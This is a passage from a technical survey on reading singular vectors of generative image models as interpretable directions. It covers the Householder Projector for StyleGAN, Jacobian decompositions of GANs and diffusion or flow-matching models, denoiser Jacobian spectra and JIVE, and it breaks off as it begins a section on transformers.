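Opposite rotations can also mislead automatic scoring. Shen and Zhou summarised each direction by how much a feature's score changed over 2,000 faces. If half the pictures turn 20 degrees clockwise and the other half turn 20 degrees anticlockwise, the average change in angle is zero, so the direction would appear to have no effect on rotation even though it turns every object. Averaging the size of each turn, regardless of sign, would give 20 degrees. Plotting each turn against the object's starting angle would show whether a circular code could explain the split.

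## Eye size and expression: retraining a generator to separate its singular vectors

Shen and Zhou decomposed a trained generator's weights without changing them. In *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023) first replaced matrices inside trained StyleGANs with new ones whose singular values all equal 1 or 0. They then retrained the networks briefly and checked whether the new singular vectors were easier to name.

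### Do unequal gains mix features?

A step of size α along a singular vector moves the layer's output by ασ, where σ is the corresponding singular value. In a trained StyleGAN the singular values fall steeply, so the first few directions cause most of the change. Song and colleagues argue that these directions therefore each change several features, and show one that changes a face's eye size, shape and expression together.

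The bar decoder is a counterexample to this diagnosis. W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] has gains of 4 and 2 and mixes size with angle. The decoder diag(3, 1) separates them perfectly, even though its gains of 3 and 1 are more unequal. W mixes them because its pure "size" and "angle" directions are not perpendicular.

Equal gains help with that. A square matrix whose gains are all equal preserves the angles between directions. So if two features correspond to perpendicular changes in the layer's output, two perpendicular latent directions will each change only one of them.

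In a large matrix, though, equal gains create a different problem. StyleGAN's latent code has 512 numbers, and Song and colleagues found that 512 equal gains spread the variation so thinly that hardly any direction visibly changed the picture. This must happen in the later layers, because a unit step moves this layer's output equally far whether the matrix has 512 gains of 1 or only ten. With ten, the later layers receive only ten varying numbers from the latent code, so each has to account for more of the difference between pictures.

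### Building a matrix from reflections

The replacement matrix, which Song and colleagues call the Householder Projector, has the form

W = USVᵀ, with S = diag(1, …, 1, 0, …, 0).

S has ten ones, a number chosen because roughly that many recognisable features had been seen per layer. Training keeps S fixed and adjusts only U and V, whereas Robb and colleagues froze U and V and retrained the gains.

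U and V must keep perpendicular columns of length 1 throughout training, and an ordinary training step would spoil this by nudging every entry separately. Song and colleagues therefore build both matrices from Householder reflections. For any nonzero vector h, the reflection is

H = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖².

It reverses the part of a vector that lies along h and leaves the rest alone, like a mirror perpendicular to h. With h = (1, −1), for example, H swaps the two coordinates and sends (3, 1) to (1, 3), which has the same length. To see that this always holds, note that H equals its own transpose, so

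HᵀH = I − 4hhᵀ/‖h‖² + 4h(hᵀh)hᵀ/‖h‖⁴ = I,

and ‖Hx‖² = xᵀHᵀHx = ‖x‖².

A product of reflections also preserves length, and every n × n orthogonal matrix is a product of at most n of them. Training changes the vectors h, but the formula turns any nonzero h into an exact reflection, so U and V stay orthogonal without a penalty term. Multiplying hundreds of reflections one after another is slow, but a standard way of grouping them cut the time for a 512 × 512 matrix from 68 milliseconds to 2.7.

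Song and colleagues take the SVD of the original matrix, keep its U and V as a better starting point than random numbers, and discard its singular values. They put a projector in every layer of StyleGAN2 and in every fourth layer of StyleGAN3. They then retrain the whole generator and discriminator for about 1 per cent of the original number of steps, which for faces took an hour and a half on four graphics cards. They describe no extra loss term that rewards separate features.

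### Smoother pictures

The experiments used six image datasets. The table compares the original networks, with directions from SeFa, to the retrained ones. The first measure is the usual distance between generated and real images. Perceptual path length is the visible change produced by a tiny step between two random codes, measured with an image-recognition network and divided by the square of the step size. The last column gives a variant by Song and colleagues in which the step is along a singular vector instead. Lower values are better for every measure.

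| Pictures | Distance from real pictures | Path length | Path length along singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (StyleGAN2) | 4.48 → 4.40 | 1,580 → 966 | 0.227 → 0.141 |
| Churches (StyleGAN2) | 4.61 → 3.72 | 531 → 458 | 0.069 → 0.030 |
| Cats (StyleGAN2) | 8.37 → 8.46 | 722 → 526 | 0.141 → 0.057 |
| Painted faces (StyleGAN3) | 15.33 → 16.89 | 5,626 → 4,193 | 2.991 → 0.099 |
| Animal faces (StyleGAN3) | 4.40 → 4.98 | 2,194 → 2,052 | 0.470 → 0.070 |
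| Clothed people (StyleGAN3) | 2.54 → 4.17 | 1,621 → 1,549 | 0.370 → 0.119 |

Retraining preserved image quality in StyleGAN2 but reduced it in StyleGAN3, most of all for clothed people. Song and colleagues suspect the drop came from their batch size, which was half that of the original training. Raising the batch size from 8 to 32 did improve quality for churches, lowering the distance from 5.78 to 3.72.

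Two earlier retraining methods achieved much of the same smoothness on faces. Song and colleagues retrained the same network for the same number of steps with Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization and the Hessian Penalty, which add penalties to the loss instead of rebuilding the matrix. These methods reduced the path length to 988 and 993, close to the projector's 966. The projector had a clearer lead along singular vectors, with 0.141 against 0.204 and 0.207.

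That last measure is a poor guide to whether a direction is worth naming, because a direction that does nothing gets a perfect score. On churches, a projector with all 512 gains equal to 1 scored 0.025, better than the 0.030 of the ten-gain version, although its traversals showed almost no change. Song and colleagues concede that the better score may reflect this lack of variation. On cats, swapping in the projector lowered the score from 0.141 to 0.101 before any retraining, which was nearly half of the eventual improvement, while the distance from real pictures more than doubled, to 18.97.

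For small steps, the measure also doesn't distinguish separated directions from mixed ones. The squared change in the bar decoder's output is 16 along v₁ and 4 along v₂, an average of 10. It is 10 along each latent axis, and every other perpendicular pair also averages 10. Likewise, the average over ten perpendicular directions depends on the space they span, not on which features each one changes.

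### Glasses, smiles and pose

The attribute scores are better evidence. Song and colleagues reproduced the same 2,000 faces in each network, moved them along the candidate directions, and used attribute predictors to measure how strongly each feature correlated with the steps. For each feature, they gave its name to the direction with the highest correlation. The table gives each feature's share of a direction's total correlation, with the projector's result first and SeFa's in brackets.

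| Direction named | Identity | Pose | Age | Gender | Glasses | Smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.11 (0.44) | 0.57 (0.48) | 0.04 (0.05) | 0.04 (0.01) | 0.11 (0.01) | 0.13 (0.00) |
| Age | 0.02 (0.43) | 0.05 (0.27) | 0.67 (0.22) | 0.03 (0.05) | 0.19 (0.03) | 0.03 (0.01) |
| Gender | 0.03 (0.33) | 0.32 (0.18) | 0.02 (0.04) | 0.52 (0.40) | 0.10 (0.04) | 0.00 (0.02) |
| Glasses | 0.01 (0.27) | 0.08 (0.14) | 0.00 (0.04) | 0.02 (0.10) | 0.88 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.22) |
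| Smile | 0.02 (0.20) | 0.01 (0.08) | 0.01 (0.09) | 0.00 (0.00) | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.95 (0.61) |

The names "glasses" and "smile" now describe their directions well, whereas SeFa found no separate direction for glasses in the earlier PGGAN tests. The two competing methods that were also retrained scored only 0.42 and 0.37 for glasses, so retraining alone doesn't explain the improvement. Moving along the "age" direction still adds glasses to some extent.

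The results for pose and gender favour the projector less. Most of its advantage on these two comes from the identity column, and Song and colleagues name the predictors they used for age, gender, glasses and pose but not the one for identity. If identity is left out, pose makes up 87 per cent of what remains for SeFa's "pose" direction and 64 per cent for the projector's. For "gender" the figures are 59 and 54 per cent.

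Shares of correlation also don't measure the size of a change. A direction that steadily opens a smile by a barely visible amount, with no side effects, would score close to 1. The table also omits eye size, one of the features in the original complaint. The evidence for eye size, head length, eyebrow angle and trouser length is a set of example traversals that Song and colleagues labelled by eye. In these, SeFa's "head length" direction also changes the hairstyle, while the projector's does not.

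### Ten equal gains leave no preferred axes

Setting the gains equal removes what the SVD uses to tell directions apart. Let U₁₀ and V₁₀ be the first ten columns of U and V, so that W = U₁₀V₁₀ᵀ, and let R be any 10 × 10 rotation. Then

(U₁₀R)(V₁₀R)ᵀ = U₁₀RRᵀV₁₀ᵀ = W.

The rotated columns are also singular vectors of W. The matrix determines a ten-dimensional space of directions that affect the layer, but not the 45 angles needed to choose axes within it. If one perpendicular set separates eye size from expression, rotating those two directions by 45 degrees gives another valid set in which both directions mix the two features. Song and colleagues' claim that orthogonality guarantees separate features is therefore mathematically wrong, and they do not discuss this freedom to choose axes.

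Something other than W must determine the axes, and the initialisation is the obvious candidate. When retraining begins, the ten stored directions are the original layer's ten strongest singular vectors, including those that mix attributes. In the bar decoder, where W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]], U equals V, so setting both gains to 1 gives the identity matrix. The latent axes are now a perpendicular pair that change size and angle separately, but equalising the gains has not moved the stored directions onto them. The stored v₁ is still (1, 1)/√2, and a step of 0.25 along it makes the bar 19 per cent longer and turns it by 10 degrees.

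Retraining can't correct this through the loss, because the loss depends on the pictures, and the pictures depend on U and V only through W, so every rotated set gives the same loss. Common optimisers scale each parameter's steps separately, so the particular reflections may have some effect on the result, but there is no reason for that effect to favour "expression" over a blend.

The directions also depend on how they are extracted. The instructions in *HouseholderGAN*, the paper's code published by KingJamesSong, call for a separate factorisation step after training, but they don't specify whether that step reads the stored V or computes a new SVD. With equal gains, rounding error would determine the axes of a new SVD.

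The experiments don't establish what determined the axes. Starting from random U and V gave smoothness scores on faces almost as good as starting from the original ones (979 against 966, and 0.160 against 0.141 along the singular vectors), but these scores are weak evidence of whether the directions match nameable attributes. A better test would apply a random rotation to the ten stored directions and recompute the attribute table. If the rotated directions isolated glasses and smiles equally well, the result would be due to the ten-dimensional bottleneck or to picking the best of many candidates. If they did much worse, training would have found meaningful axes in a way the paper doesn't explain.

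The bottleneck could plausibly make directions in the intermediate code w cleaner even though the generated faces keep the same statistics. A generator has to reproduce the correlation between age and glasses, and StyleGAN can do so either in the layers that turn z into w or in the matrices that act on w. With equal gains, the matrices can no longer stretch a combination such as "older with glasses" more than "older without". Directions in w can then become cleaner if the earlier layers produce the correlation instead.

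### Unequal treatment as a way to choose axes

An earlier design avoided the tie. In *Towards Disentangling Latent Space for Unsupervised Semantic Face Editing*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2020) built a face generator's convolution weights as U diag(s) Vᵀ, calculated the gains s from the latent code, and added a penalty that pushes U and V towards orthogonality. Because the gains differ from picture to picture, rotating U and V together would change the pictures, so the channels are fixed. The channels still did not match features one to one. Editing a single attribute changed many gains across several layers, and Liu and colleagues point out that ageing a face may also turn its hair grey, so that "age" and "hair colour" draw on the same channel. They applied the penalty only to the early layers because it badly hurt performance in the later ones.

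Work from 2026 on related networks mostly constrains the latent code or the whole decoder rather than one weight matrix, but the same problem arises. *From Core to Detail* (2026) argues for decoders whose latent axes cause perpendicular changes in the output, because rotating normally distributed codes destroys this property while leaving the output distribution the same. This argument holds for diag(3, 1), whose columns are no longer perpendicular after a 45-degree rotation, but not for the identity matrix, whose columns stay perpendicular under any rotation. Orthogonality can therefore identify axes only when the gains differ, and the Householder Projector makes them equal. The paper also conjectures that such decoders cannot represent every distribution, and recommends a soft penalty over a strict constraint.

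*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) uses the range of the codes as the missing information. When that range was known, a decoder with an orthogonal Jacobian recovered the true factors, up to rigid movements that map the range onto itself. If the codes fill a square, for example, the only such movements are quarter turns and reflections.

*Orthogonal Dendritic Intrinsic Networks* (2026) deliberately makes the latent numbers unequal by training its decoder to work from the first number alone, then from the first two, and so on. This forces the most useful variation into the earliest numbers. The paper claims that independent training runs then assign the same variation to the same numbers. Bao and colleagues got a similar ordering in linear autoencoders by penalising each latent number differently. *PCA-VAE* (2026) also orders its perpendicular axes by how much information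 they carry, but it supports the axes' names by perturbing the code of a held-out face and looking at the results.

An ordinary weight penalty can also select one of several equally good solutions. In the small two-layer network of *Learning the identity* (2026), training noise favours all orthogonal matrices equally, and the penalty then selects the identity from among them. The penalty would not help with Householder reflections, because shrinking h does not change the reflection.

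A concept may span several channels, even when each channel is uniquely determined. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) compares latent features limited to a single channel with features that can combine several. The combined features reconstructed the data better and captured structure that single channels missed, although the paper describes them as harder to interpret.

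### The directions belong to the altered generator

Retraining also changes the generator being studied. Song and colleagues adjusted all of its parameters, and they note that the interpretable directions change with each retrained model, so they scored each model along its own directions. Finding a clean "glasses" direction after retraining therefore shows that a StyleGAN can have one, but not that the original generator had one that SeFa missed.

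This hardly matters for editing pictures, as long as the pictures stay good, but it makes the new names at best hypotheses about what the original network learned. Pushing the original generator along the retrained directions and scoring the same attributes would test them, but Song and colleagues report no such comparison. Retraining did preserve the layer-by-layer order, in which early layers change geometry, middle layers change local details such as the mouth and eyes, and late layers change overall appearance.

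## Diffusion models and generators: singular vectors of the whole decoder

Song and colleagues rebuilt a generator's weight matrices to get clearer directions, but the visible effect of a direction still depended on the layers after each matrix. Other researchers leave the weights unchanged and decompose the derivative of the whole decoder, which maps a latent code to an image.

### Multiplying in the later layers

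Write the decoder as G(z) = h(Wz + b), where W is the first weight matrix and h stands for all the later layers. The Jacobian J of G at a code z contains the derivative of every output number with respect to every latent number. By the chain rule,

J = MW,

where M is the Jacobian of h at the point y = Wz + b. A small step α along a unit vector v changes the output by about αJv. The SVD of J therefore does for the whole decoder what the SVD of W does for its first layer, ranking latent directions by how much a small step changes the finished output.

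The later layers can reverse the ranking. Take the bar decoder with W = diag(3, 1), whose first channel carries log-size and whose second carries angle, and let the later layers multiply the two channels by 1/6 and 2. Then

J = diag(1/6, 2) · diag(3, 1) = diag(0.5, 2).

A unit step along (1, 0) now makes the bar only 65 per cent longer, while a unit step along (0, 1) turns it by 115 degrees. The top singular vector of W, (1, 0), now has the weakest effect on the output, so someone who looked only at that vector would study size and miss the larger effect of rotation.

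The Jacobian J also removes the ambiguity from rescaling rows of W. Doubling a row of W and halving the matching column of M leaves MW unchanged, so the singular vectors of J depend only on what the decoder computes and on how we measure the latent code and the output.

A single direction can still mix several features, as with W = [[3, 1], [1, 3]] when the later layers do nothing.

### Directions that turn with the code

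In a nonlinear decoder, M depends on y and therefore on z, so each latent code has its own Jacobian and singular vectors. A direction computed at one code may have a different effect, or a different rank, at another.

Suppose a decoder treats its two latent numbers as a point on a plane, at distance r from the origin and angle φ, and draws a bar with log-size 2r and angle φ. A small step away from the origin changes only the bar's size, with a gain of 2, while a small step at right angles to that changes only its angle, with a gain of 1/r. At the code (1, 0), the strongest direction, v₁, is (1, 0), and it changes the size. At the code (0, 1), the size direction is (0, 1), and a small step along (1, 0) turns the bar instead. The ranking also changes with r. At r = 0.25, the gain for angle is 4, so the strongest direction there changes the angle.

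The length of the step also matters. A straight step of 1 from (1, 0) along (0, 1) turns the bar by 45 degrees but also makes it 2.3 times as long. Recomputing the direction after every small move would trace a circle, and a path of length 1 around that circle would turn the bar by 57 degrees without changing its length. So one can either take a straight step and accept that its effect changes along the way, or follow a curved path by repeatedly recomputing the SVD of the Jacobian.

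### Digits, bedrooms and faces

Cheung, Bansal and colleagues made early use of the method in *Discovering Hidden Factors of Variation in Deep Networks* (2014). They trained an autoencoder to encode each MNIST image as a digit label and two numbers for style. For each of the ten digits, they set both style numbers to zero and computed how the output image responded to small changes in each of the decoder's inner layers.

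One layer after the code, a few singular values were much larger than the rest. The strongest direction produced a template of the digit, except for the digit 1, and the other directions made small adjustments to its style. At the next layer, the singular values were closer together, so Cheung and colleagues displayed randomly chosen columns of the Jacobian instead of singular vectors. The effects of these columns covered smaller areas and were harder to interpret.

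These pictures show the effect of a very small step. The evidence about larger steps covers only steps along the two latent axes, the style numbers themselves. Their derivatives resembled the changes in longer traversals, one of which slanted the digits as the number approached two standard deviations.

Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2019), in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*, decomposed the Jacobian of entire GANs and followed its singular vectors along curved paths. At each latent code, they computed the k-th right singular vector, flipped its sign if it pointed backward along the path, took a small step, and repeated. In some runs they also blended each new direction with the previous one to smooth the path. On a bedroom generator with a 256-dimensional latent space, following the first singular vector, v₁, moved the camera around the room while keeping the room's contents.

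On faces, the meaning of v₁ varied from one starting face to the next. Ramesh and colleagues followed it from four starting codes. The first path turned the head, the second changed gender, the third changed hair length and the fourth changed hair colour. Each path still tended to change only one or two attributes at a time, so the local directions were useful.

A direction could also change its meaning along a single path. In a GAN trained on the simple shapes of dSprites, following v₁ first shrank a square, then turned it into a heart, enlarged it and began to rotate it. This generator had only three latent numbers for shape, size, angle and position, so some of these properties had to share a number. The meaning of v₁ can also change when two directions swap rank. In the decoder with log-size 2r, following v₁ inwards shrinks the bar until r = 0.5, where the gains for size and angle are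 equal and v₁ switches from size to angle.

To make straight steps more reliable, Ramesh and colleagues added a penalty during training that pulls the leading singular vectors towards the latent axes. For v₁ alone, the penalty subtracts the square of the vector's first entry, a, and adds the squares of the others. These squares sum to 1, so the penalty equals

(1 − a²) − a² = 1 − 2a²,

which is smallest when v₁ lies along the first axis. A few multiplications by JᵀJ give an estimate of v₁ that is good enough for this purpose. On dSprites, training with this penalty on three vectors straightened the curved paths and lined them up with the axes. Ordinary GANs did not align by themselves, even with few latent numbers, whereas β-VAEs did, as Rolínek and colleagues also found. Alignment means that changing one latent number has the same rank of effect everywhere.

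### Measuring change as people see it

The singular vectors of J depend on how one measures changes in the output, and pixel differences poorly match what people notice. Shifting a striped shirt by the width of one stripe changes thousands of pixels, but a viewer would hardly notice.

Wang and Ponce, in *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, measured differences with LPIPS, which compares how the first few layers of an image-recognition network respond to two pictures and agrees fairly well with human judgements of similarity. If φ(G(z)) is the list of those responses and J is its Jacobian, a small step δ changes the responses by a squared distance of about

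δᵀJᵀJδ.

Decomposing H = JᵀJ is the same calculation as before, except that the recognition network's layers are added after the generator's. The eigenvalues of H are the squared gains.

Wang and Ponce computed H at 100 to 1,000 random codes in each of several GANs, including BigGAN, PGGAN and StyleGAN2. In every GAN, the eigenvalues fell steeply and spanned five to ten orders of magnitude. BigGAN's top directions changed which way an animal's head faced, its size and its apparent distance. Lower-ranked ones changed the background, the shading or hard-to-see details.

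They then tested whether directions that strongly change the picture at one code also do so at another. They took the eigenvectors at one code, measured how strongly each one changed the picture at a second code, and correlated the logarithms of these measurements with those of the second code's own eigenvalues. The average correlation was 0.93 for BigGAN and between 0.92 and 0.99 for simpler generators that, like the early DCGAN, use the code only at the start. For StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, it was 0.64 to 0.73 for the original code z but 0.87 to 0.89 for the intermediate code w.

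The difference between z and w supports SeFa's choice to work with w in StyleGAN. The eight layers that turn z into w are nonlinear, so a fixed direction has a more consistent effect in w than in z.

High correlations are weaker evidence that directions keep their meanings. Suppose the top two eigenvalues are 16 and 4, and the singular vectors at a second code have turned by 45 degrees relative to those at the first. Each old direction now mixes the two features equally, with a response of 10. The two values have moved by only 0.2 and 0.4 orders of magnitude, which hardly affects a correlation across a spectrum that spans six orders of magnitude. The test can therefore show that the same group of directions is strong almost everywhere even if "pose" and "size" trade places within the group. That could reconcile these results with Ramesh and colleagues' results on faces, although the generators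 also differed.

*Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) uses local directions for a different reason. A network produces StyleGAN2's codes w, so they may not fill the whole space, and the paper assumes that they lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions. Moving a code in a straight line eventually takes it off this surface, and the generator then receives a code unlike any it received in training. The paper therefore uses the output directions of the Jacobian from z to w, which run along the surface at each code, and calls them the Local Basis. These directions describe how codes can move along the surface, whereas the right singular vectors of the later layers describe how strongly the picture responds.

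### Why random directions look alike

A comparison with random directions is a natural control, but it needs careful reading. Along a random unit vector v, the squared response is

‖Jv‖² = σ₁²(v·v₁)² + σ₂²(v·v₂)² + …,

a weighted average of all the squared gains. In a space with many dimensions, every random vector spreads its length over all the channels in nearly the same way, so all random vectors produce about the same amount of change. Wang and Ponce show that, with n latent numbers, the variance of the response across random directions is 2/(n + 2) times the variance among the eigenvalues. For BigGAN's 256-dimensional space, the standard deviation is about 11 times smaller.

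Directions in BigGAN's latent space differ in how much they change the image, but random directions each produce a reasonable amount of change, so someone who tried only those could conclude that all directions are much the same. Wang and Ponce call this an illusion of isotropy.

The average also depends on the fraction of channels that are strong. If k of d channels have a gain of 1 and the rest have a gain of 0, a random direction has a mean squared response of k/d. With k = 50 and d = 256 that is 0.20, but with d = 65,536, the size of the latent code in a recent text-to-image model, it is 0.0008. A random step of the same length can therefore change the picture in a GAN but barely change it in a model with a much larger code.

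### A decoder made of many steps

Diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models have codes of this kind. A flow-matching model starts from random noise with as many numbers as the final picture. At each step, a network computes a velocity from the current noisy picture, and the sampler moves the picture slightly in that direction. If the starting noise is the latent code, the decoder is the whole sequence of steps, called the flow map.

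In the simplest sampler, a step of length Δt replaces x with x + Δt·u(x), where u is the velocity. The Jacobian of the flow map is then

J = (I + ΔtA_N) … (I + ΔtA₂)(I + ΔtA₁),

where Aᵢ is the Jacobian of the velocity at step i. The identity matrix I appears in each factor because the sampler adds the velocity to the existing picture instead of replacing it. No weight matrix contains this part, and the same weights act at every step on a different picture. No single W therefore stands at the entrance to the decoder, as it does in PGGAN.

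*Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators* reports an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers each. The flow map's Jacobian, J, therefore has 3,072 rows and columns. The experiment approximates the leading singular vectors of J without writing out the full matrix. It does this by multiplying vectors by J and Jᵀ, which requires only evaluating the model and its derivatives.

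The experiment then shifted the starting noise of two generated pictures, an aeroplane and a car, by a distance of 0.55, about one per cent of the length of a typical noise vector. Shifts in random directions left both pictures almost unchanged, but shifts of the same size along the first three right singular vectors changed the aeroplane's shape and the front or side of the car. The paper describes the changes across its examples as affecting pose, shape, viewpoint or background. Directions further down the list had much weaker effects.

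The paper's theory offers an explanation. It assumes that realistic pictures form a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Any small change to the noisy picture has a part that runs along the surface and a part that points away from it. For an idealised flow, the paper proves that the first part survives to the end, while the second shrinks by a factor of

(1 − t)/(1 − t₀)

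between times t₀ and t, where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished picture). If the surface has fewer than 100 dimensions, as the estimates the paper cites suggest, a random direction in 3,072 dimensions has on average less than 3.3 per cent of its squared length along it.

A test on MNIST digits fits this account. For random pushes at t = 0, 24 of 784 dimensions captured 95 per cent of the variance in the final changes. For pushes at t = 0.75, it took 181 dimensions. The later pushes had less time to shrink. The formula predicts that when the test stopped at t = 0.99, about 1 per cent of the unrealistic part of a push made near the start would remain, compared with about 4 per cent for a push made at t = 0.75.

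The CIFAR-10 result is good evidence that the leading singular vectors are unusually strong, but weak evidence for any particular label. It rests on two starting pictures inspected by eye, and labels such as "pose" and "shape" describe the leading directions as a group instead of assigning one feature to each. The random control shows only that the singular vectors change the picture more than directions with no visible effect, and any direction along the surface might do the same. A random mixture of v₁, v₂ and v₃ would be a stricter control. If such mixtures changed shape or viewpoint just as cleanly, the three-dimensional space would be worth interpreting, but its individual axes would not.

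### Directions at different noise levels

One can differentiate a single step instead of the whole sequence. At every noise level, the denoiser in a diffusion or flow-matching model predicts the clean picture from a noisy one. Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) studied the Jacobian of this prediction in *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*.

Write the noisy picture as tx + (1 − t)ε, where x is the clean picture and ε is noise. Many different clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. An ideal denoiser predicts their average, and its Jacobian is

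J = t/(1 − t)² · C,

where C is the covariance of those possible pictures. The leading directions are therefore the principal components of what the denoiser can't yet tell. If it can see a face but not which way the face is looking, the leading direction may turn the head. A covariance matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so for an ideal denoiser the input and output directions coincide and the eigenvalues are the singular values. A trained network only approximates this.

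The noise level affects how well the SVD separates directions. Suppose clean pictures have two independent, normally distributed features with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. For a feature with standard deviation s, the formula gives a gain of ts²/(t²s² + (1 − t)²).

| t | Gain, wide feature | Gain, narrow feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (mostly noise) | 1.00 | 0.03 | 32.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 4.5 |
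| 0.9 (nearly clean) | 1.11 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

In the early steps, while the picture is mostly noise, the denoiser responds almost entirely to the feature that varies most. Near the end, both gains are close to 1, so small errors in the network could rotate the two singular vectors a long way within their plane. The early steps give better-defined directions in this example, although they favour whatever varies most, as PCA does.

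Graikos and colleagues compared three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs: a small one (SiT-S), a large one (SiT-XL), and the large one with an extra training signal (SiT-XL+REPA). At each of 19 noise levels, they estimated the ten leading directions and their gains for each of 100 noisy photographs. The models that generate better pictures had larger gains, especially in the early and middle steps. The models' average denoising errors did not show this order. When the researchers pushed a noisy picture along its leading directions, the small model's predictions varied less, while those of the larger models changed in sharper and more meaningful ways.

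Three models are too few to show that larger gains cause better pictures, so Graikos and colleagues also changed the gains during training. They gave SiT-S a second, slightly altered copy of each noisy picture and trained it to predict the same clean one. Random alterations penalise the response in all directions. Alterations along the denoiser's current error instead encourage a larger response in the directions with the largest gains, because an ideal denoiser's errors lie mostly along those directions. Without guidance from class labels at sampling time, the distance from real pictures fell from 59.8 to 56.1 with a mild random penalty, to 54.4 with the error-based one, and to 52.4 with both. A random penalty ten times stronger made the pictures worse.

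The best results came from strengthening the leading directions while weakening the response to random ones, whereas Song and colleagues set the gains equal. The two studies used different networks and matrices, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the denoiser results are another reason to doubt that unequal gains are a fault in themselves. Graikos and colleagues did not score attributes, so their results don't show whether the stronger directions are easier to name.

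### Pushing text-to-image models

*JIVE* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies the leading singular vectors at a much larger scale to get more varied pictures from one prompt. Text-to-image models that finish in a few steps tend to return similar compositions from different noise. JIVE shifts the noise once, before sampling begins, by a random mixture of the leading right singular vectors of J. Here J describes how the noise affects a one-step prediction of the finished picture.

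For FLUX.1-schnell, the code has 64 × 64 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, so J has over four billion entries. JIVE avoids computing them by starting from a random vector w and multiplying it by J and then by Jᵀ, which gives

JᵀJw = σ₁²(w·v₁)v₁ + σ₂²(w·v₂)v₂ + ….

Each multiplication magnifies the strong directions relative to the weak ones. One round took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single run of the network. The next table gives the share of a push's squared length that falls within the four strongest directions, and the push's first-order effect relative to that of a typical random push.

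| Model and push | Share in top four directions | Relative effect |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, random | 0.006% | 1 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, one round of JᵀJ | 91.5% | 198 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo, random | 0.0015% | 1 |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo, one round of JᵀJ | 91.6% | 322 |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the stronger directions also made finished pictures more varied. On FLUX with a single sampling step, random pushes produced almost none of the gain in variety that the Jacobian pushes did. Lengthening the random push can't make up the difference, because matching the first-order effect of a Jacobian push of length 8 would require a random push of length almost 1,600, about six times the length of the noise.

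The main test used four-step FLUX to generate 16 pictures for each of 1,632 prompts, with a push of length 12, about 5 per cent of the length of the noise. OSCAR, one of the alternatives, pushes the pictures in a batch away from one another, and CADS adds noise to the text prompt's internal representation. The variety score estimates how many distinct pictures there are among the 16, using features from an image-recognition network.

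| Method | Variety | Pixel distance between pictures | Match to prompt | Image quality | Human preference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 3.23 | 310 | 32.2 | 0.671 | 29.7 |
| OSCAR | 3.26 | 313 | 32.2 | 0.666 | 29.7 |
| JIVE | 4.40 | 442 | 31.6 | 0.612 | 26.9 |
| CADS | 5.08 | 338 | 30.8 | 0.679 | 28.6 |

JIVE changed the pixels most, as one would expect from singular vectors, but CADS produced more variety in recognisable content. JIVE also had the lowest scores for image quality and human preference. When a direction changes the output most, part of that change can be a loss of image quality.

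These experiments don't need to name individual directions, and they give little support for doing so. JIVE draws random mixtures within the leading subspace, so the particular axes the SVD returns don't matter. The pushes are also too large for a first-order description. For the prompt "A scientist", they produced different people against different backgrounds, whereas a left singular vector describes only a small change to one picture.

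### When the weights are enough

For a linear decoder, J = W at every code, and decomposing the weights loses nothing. For a nonlinear decoder with a single first matrix, such as PGGAN, one can average JᵀJ over many codes and get

WᵀEW,

where E is the average of MᵀM. The eigenvectors of this matrix are fixed directions that take the later layers into account. Wang and Ponce's correlations suggest that such an average is reasonable for many GANs, because the same directions tend to be strong throughout the latent space.

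The formula also shows what a weight-only method such as SeFa assumes. If E is a multiple of the identity matrix, the later layers treat all directions alike on average, and W gives both the right directions and the right order. If E only rescales the left singular vectors of W by different amounts, the directions are still right but the order may be wrong, as with diag(3, 1) and diag(1/6, 2). For any other E, W gives the wrong directions.

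The later layers cannot reverse the order of two directions if their gains in W differ enough. Let κ be the largest gain of M divided by its smallest. If W responds more than κ times as strongly to one direction as to another, then J also responds more strongly to the first. In the reversed example, κ is 12, but the gains of W differ only by a factor of 3. Deep networks that discard some changes completely have an infinite κ, so this guarantee rarely applies to them, and the order has to be checked by experiment.

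That check involves adding a small step along each singular vector of W, decoding the result and measuring how much the picture changed, ideally with a perceptual distance. It takes little computation, since 50 directions and 100 starting codes require only 5,100 pictures, including the unaltered ones. If the measured order roughly follows the singular values and varies little between codes, the weights are an adequate guide to which directions change the picture most. If one direction ranks 2nd for some codes and 30th for others, a single global ranking is misleading, and local Jacobians are worth the extra computation.

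Diffusion and flow-matching models offer no such shortcut for the whole process from noise to picture. The directions that Anand and colleagues get from attention weights can still serve as candidates for editing, because one can test each by its effect on the finished picture. But the strength of that effect depends on the starting noise, the noise level at which the edit is made and all the later steps, as well as on the weights.

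## Language and vision transformers: reading singular vectors as words

Researchers have to decode pictures and compare them to find out what a direction does in an image generator. A language model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary, so researchers can multiply a direction by a single matrix to get a ranked list of words without running the model. They then name the direction after the words at the top.

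The shortcut makes it practical to label thousands of directions, but it tests only whether a direction has a readable label, meaning that the words on its list share a theme. A traversal also tests whether changing the direction alters the model's behaviour as the label predicts. Checking that prediction requires an intervention, such as removing or scaling a channel, and a comparison with the same intervention on other channels.

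### What the layers add up

Language models and many image-recognition networks are transformers. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model from OpenAI, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token.

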